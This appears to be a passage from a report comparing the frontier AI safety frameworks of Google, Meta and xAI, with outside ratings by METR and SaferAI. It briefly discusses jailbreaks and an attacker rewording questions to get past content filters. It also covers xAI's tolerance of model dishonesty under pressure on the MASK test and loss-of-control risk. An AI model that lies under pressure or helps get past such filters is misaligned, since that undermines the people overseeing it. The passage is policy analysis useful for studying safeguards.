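Google bases its cyber threshold on estimates of what an attack costs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how staff studied several high-impact attacks and worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, then considered how far AI could reduce it. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 pays people to find and exploit flaws. A model that halved the cost of that step would cut the total to $700,000, and more criminals could afford the attack.

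Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026, under the previous version of the framework. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, reports that Google found the model better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, and that it had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google kept its mitigations active and published the finding in the model card, Google's name for a system card.

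Gemini 3 Pro had also reached the alert threshold, and Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, so at least three models had triggered much the same warning. Google hasn't published a number for the critical level, so readers can't tell how far below it Gemini 3.1 Pro was. Google says that mitigations remain active, but not which ones, if any, it added because of the alert.

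An alert is still more informative than reporting only that a model is below the threshold. Anyone following Google's model cards can see that a problem has been approaching for a year, while a company with only one threshold might report nothing until a model had crossed it.

### Why Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon

Google went further with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public, giving it first to vetted cybersecurity experts so that hackers couldn't misuse it, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Early testers had used Argon to find a flaw that other advanced models had missed in software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed patients' personal information, and a criminal could have used Argon to find it and steal the information.

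The experts got access through Google's Fairwind Program for trusted cyber defenders. Google planned to use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards before widening access, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google also gave the US government early access under a voluntary process. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paying developers and Google AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, but that Google had given no date for a general launch.

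Google's framework doesn't tie access limits to any capability level, so nobody could have predicted this restriction from it. Access limits affect the decision indirectly, because Google may judge the residual risk to be lower when it releases a model privately to a few people. It may also skip the full capability assessment for a small group of trusted testers if it would accept the risk of giving them a model that had reached a critical level.

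Google assessed Argon and published the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Two Google staff members, Dragan and Popa (2026), then published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on 13 October. The report compares Argon with the critical levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and includes independent external testing on each. It also covers tests of the safeguards, including how well they resist jailbreaks and how severe each jailbreak is. It isn't clear that California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose such tests.

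Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI development, although AI was automating some components. A month later, Anthropic declared that its own threshold for automated research had been met. AI may be accelerating research by different amounts at the two companies, but their thresholds also differ. Google's critical level for acceleration requires that Google has used the model and that progress has already sped up substantially, whereas Anthropic also counts acceleration that it expects.

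### Meta: a release decision for each tier

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, which the company used in 2025, started from outcomes it wanted to prevent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes several of them. One was the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios, such as a small group of such people learning to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. It then placed a model in a tier according to how much it helped:

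| Tier | How far the model helps with a threat scenario | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Limited uplift | Release |
| High | Greater uplift, without making the scenario possible | Do not release |
| Critical | Uniquely makes the scenario possible, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development |

As the third column shows, Meta's framework was unusually clear about what the company would do at each tier. Google's framework states that someone will review the residual risk. If Heron had been Meta's model and staff had placed it in the high tier, Meta would have had to reduce the risk before releasing it, but the tiers didn't specify which safeguards to use.

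The word "uniquely" weakened the top tier. If a rival's model already let novices carry out the scenario, Meta could say that its own model didn't uniquely enable it. In the earlier example of five companies whose models each add 5 points of uplift, none would have to stop development under this rule unless one model made the scenario possible before the others did.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the framework as broader and more rigorous, with loss of control added to chemical, biological and cyber risks. Meta promises to deploy only models that meet the framework's standards, but the announcement doesn't mention the three tiers or say whether Meta would still stop development at the highest one.

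In the new policy, Meta also promises to publish Safety & Preparedness Reports for its most capable models. These reports will give test results, the limitations Meta is still working on, and the reasons for its deployment decisions. California's legislators dropped from SB 53 a requirement to publish such reasons, so Meta has promised more on this point than the state requires.

The first report covered Muse Spark, a reasoning model that Meta introduced the same day. Staff tested it before adding safeguards, to see what the model can do, and again afterward, to see what an ordinary user could get from it. Meta concluded that the safeguards were strong in every risk category it measured, and that the model lacked the autonomy needed to pose a loss-of-control risk.

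Meta applies the same standards whether or not it publishes a model's weights, and it tests models before and after adding safeguards. When the weights are public, an attacker can remove the safeguards, so the results from before they were added are a better guide to the capabilities the attacker would have.

### xAI: one answer in twenty

xAI took a more numerical approach. It reported in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that Grok 4's biology capabilities significantly exceeded those of human experts, but that its ability to carry out a complete cyberattack was still below a human professional's. xAI therefore needed safeguards most in biology.

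xAI (2025) explained its approach in a framework dated 30 December. With specialists from several organisations, it had identified the steps in making a biological or chemical weapon where help would matter most, such as getting restricted supplies or altering how easily a pathogen spreads. AI filters watched conversations for these topics and blocked the answers. To check the result, xAI and the biosecurity group SecureBio built a test containing both harmless and restricted questions. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones.

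A second limit concerned honesty, which xAI linked to the risk of losing control of a model. MASK, a public test, compares the answers a model gives when asked neutrally with those it gives under pressure to lie. xAI's limit was a dishonesty rate below 50% on this test.

xAI's limits applied to the system people would use, including its safeguards. Google's and OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and whether its safeguards are adequate is judged later. Anyone who had xAI's test could run it and see whether the company had kept its promise, which in principle made that promise easier to check than those of most other companies.

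### What the number proves

Suppose xAI's test had 100 restricted questions and Grok answered three. That would meet the limit and be good evidence that the filters catch most direct requests on these subjects. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the system might still answer more than one restricted question in 20. xAI didn't give the size of the test or require a margin for error.

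An attacker can also reword a question and try again. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 versions would have about an even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one version will often block the next, but a single-attempt rate doesn't measure how much persistence helps. It also doesn't distinguish an answer that gives away a trivial fact from one that supplies the step the attacker couldn't work out.

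xAI also doesn't specify the test conditions for this limit. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written about an earlier version with the same limit, points out that xAI doesn't say whether the rate applies with or without jailbreaks. A system that answers 3% of plain questions might answer most of them with a good jailbreak. The critique argues that the plan is ineffective even if xAI tests with jailbreaks.

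Even if xAI measures the rate perfectly, its limit of one in 20 stays the same however dangerous the model becomes, because xAI does not pair this control indicator with a risk indicator. By the earlier calculation, a developer would have to tighten the limit as its models improved, and xAI had no rule for doing so.

The honesty limit was too loose to offer much reassurance, because a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass. Although the limit was precise, it is hard to think of a risk that becomes acceptable at that rate of lying.

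### The numbers disappear

xAI had planned to add more limits. Instead, xAI (2026) published a framework, effective 30 June, that contains neither of the original two:

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | No number |
| Dishonesty under pressure | Less than 1 in 2 on MASK | No number |
| Tests | Named, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench | Not named |
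| Help with cyberattacks | xAI's models below a human professional; basic refusals only | Frontier models can already help meaningfully; refusal training, filters and monitoring |
| Decision to deploy | The two limits served as acceptance criteria | An overall judgement, using risk tiers that the document doesn't define |

xAI's new framework is better in some respects: it covers harmful manipulation, takes cyberattacks more seriously, and commits xAI to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. xAI may also limit a model's full functions to trusted partners and government agencies. But the framework no longer specifies a result that would stop a release.

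The June version closely follows the EU Code of Practice, which requires risk tiers to be measurable. If xAI gives European officials a fuller document, that one should define the tiers. It is less clear whether the June version has replaced the December one in California. xAI wrote in the December version that it complied with SB 53, but the June version doesn't mention the law. If the June version does apply there, xAI probably had to publish a justification, because removing the only two numerical conditions for deployment looks like a material change.

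This could also discourage other companies from publishing numbers, because critics can dispute a published figure like xAI's one in 20 much more easily than a word like "acceptable".

### How outsiders compare the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements* records which elements each of twelve companies' policies contains. All twelve include some form of accountability, eleven include security for model weights, and nine include conditions for halting a deployment. Only seven commit to tests that bring out a model's full capabilities, which is surprisingly few, since a threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate what the model can do.

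A count like this shows what has become normal in the industry but doesn't measure how strong each promise is, because a detailed standard and a single vague sentence both count as present. The survey also predates the 2026 frameworks from Google, Meta and xAI.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, tries to measure strength. The researchers scored the same number of companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The table compares the median in each area with the "peer ceiling", the score for adopting every leading practice:

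| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The gap between typical and best practice is largest in governance, where most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive is zero, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit. The highest achievable score is lowest in analysis, where even the best available practices leave most of the criteria unmet.

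The percentages rate written commitments, which may differ from what a company does, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, also at SaferAI, and Campos and Papadatos worked on both the framework and the ratings. A company that rejected the framework's approach would score badly even if its own approach worked. The researchers also say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

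Wider comparisons can rank the companies differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also grades areas such as research and governance, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. Anthropic again came first overall, but OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of external testers.

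### The vaguest link

Companies are most often vague about how well safeguards must work before a release. Most frameworks describe a dangerous capability, and all twelve in METR's survey include safeguards. But no company scores as high as 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, so there is little to measure the safeguards against. Google requires residual risk to be "acceptable", and xAI now does too. The SaferAI researchers also found that companies tend to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them, and qualify important actions with phrases such as "as appropriate".

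The companies argue that the science is changing too fast for fixed rules. Microsoft, quoted in METR's survey, says that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) says it is written for "flexibility and durability", with processes that can incorporate better tests as they mature. Google similarly argues that it can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models more advanced than today's.

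As with OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, this is a better reason to choose the methods late than to leave the required results undefined. The SaferAI researchers found that some commitments had been weakened without clear justification. They argue that outsiders need change logs that give reasons, so they can tell adaptation from backsliding. Google's framework includes a section on past changes, but xAI's June version doesn't mention the December limits.
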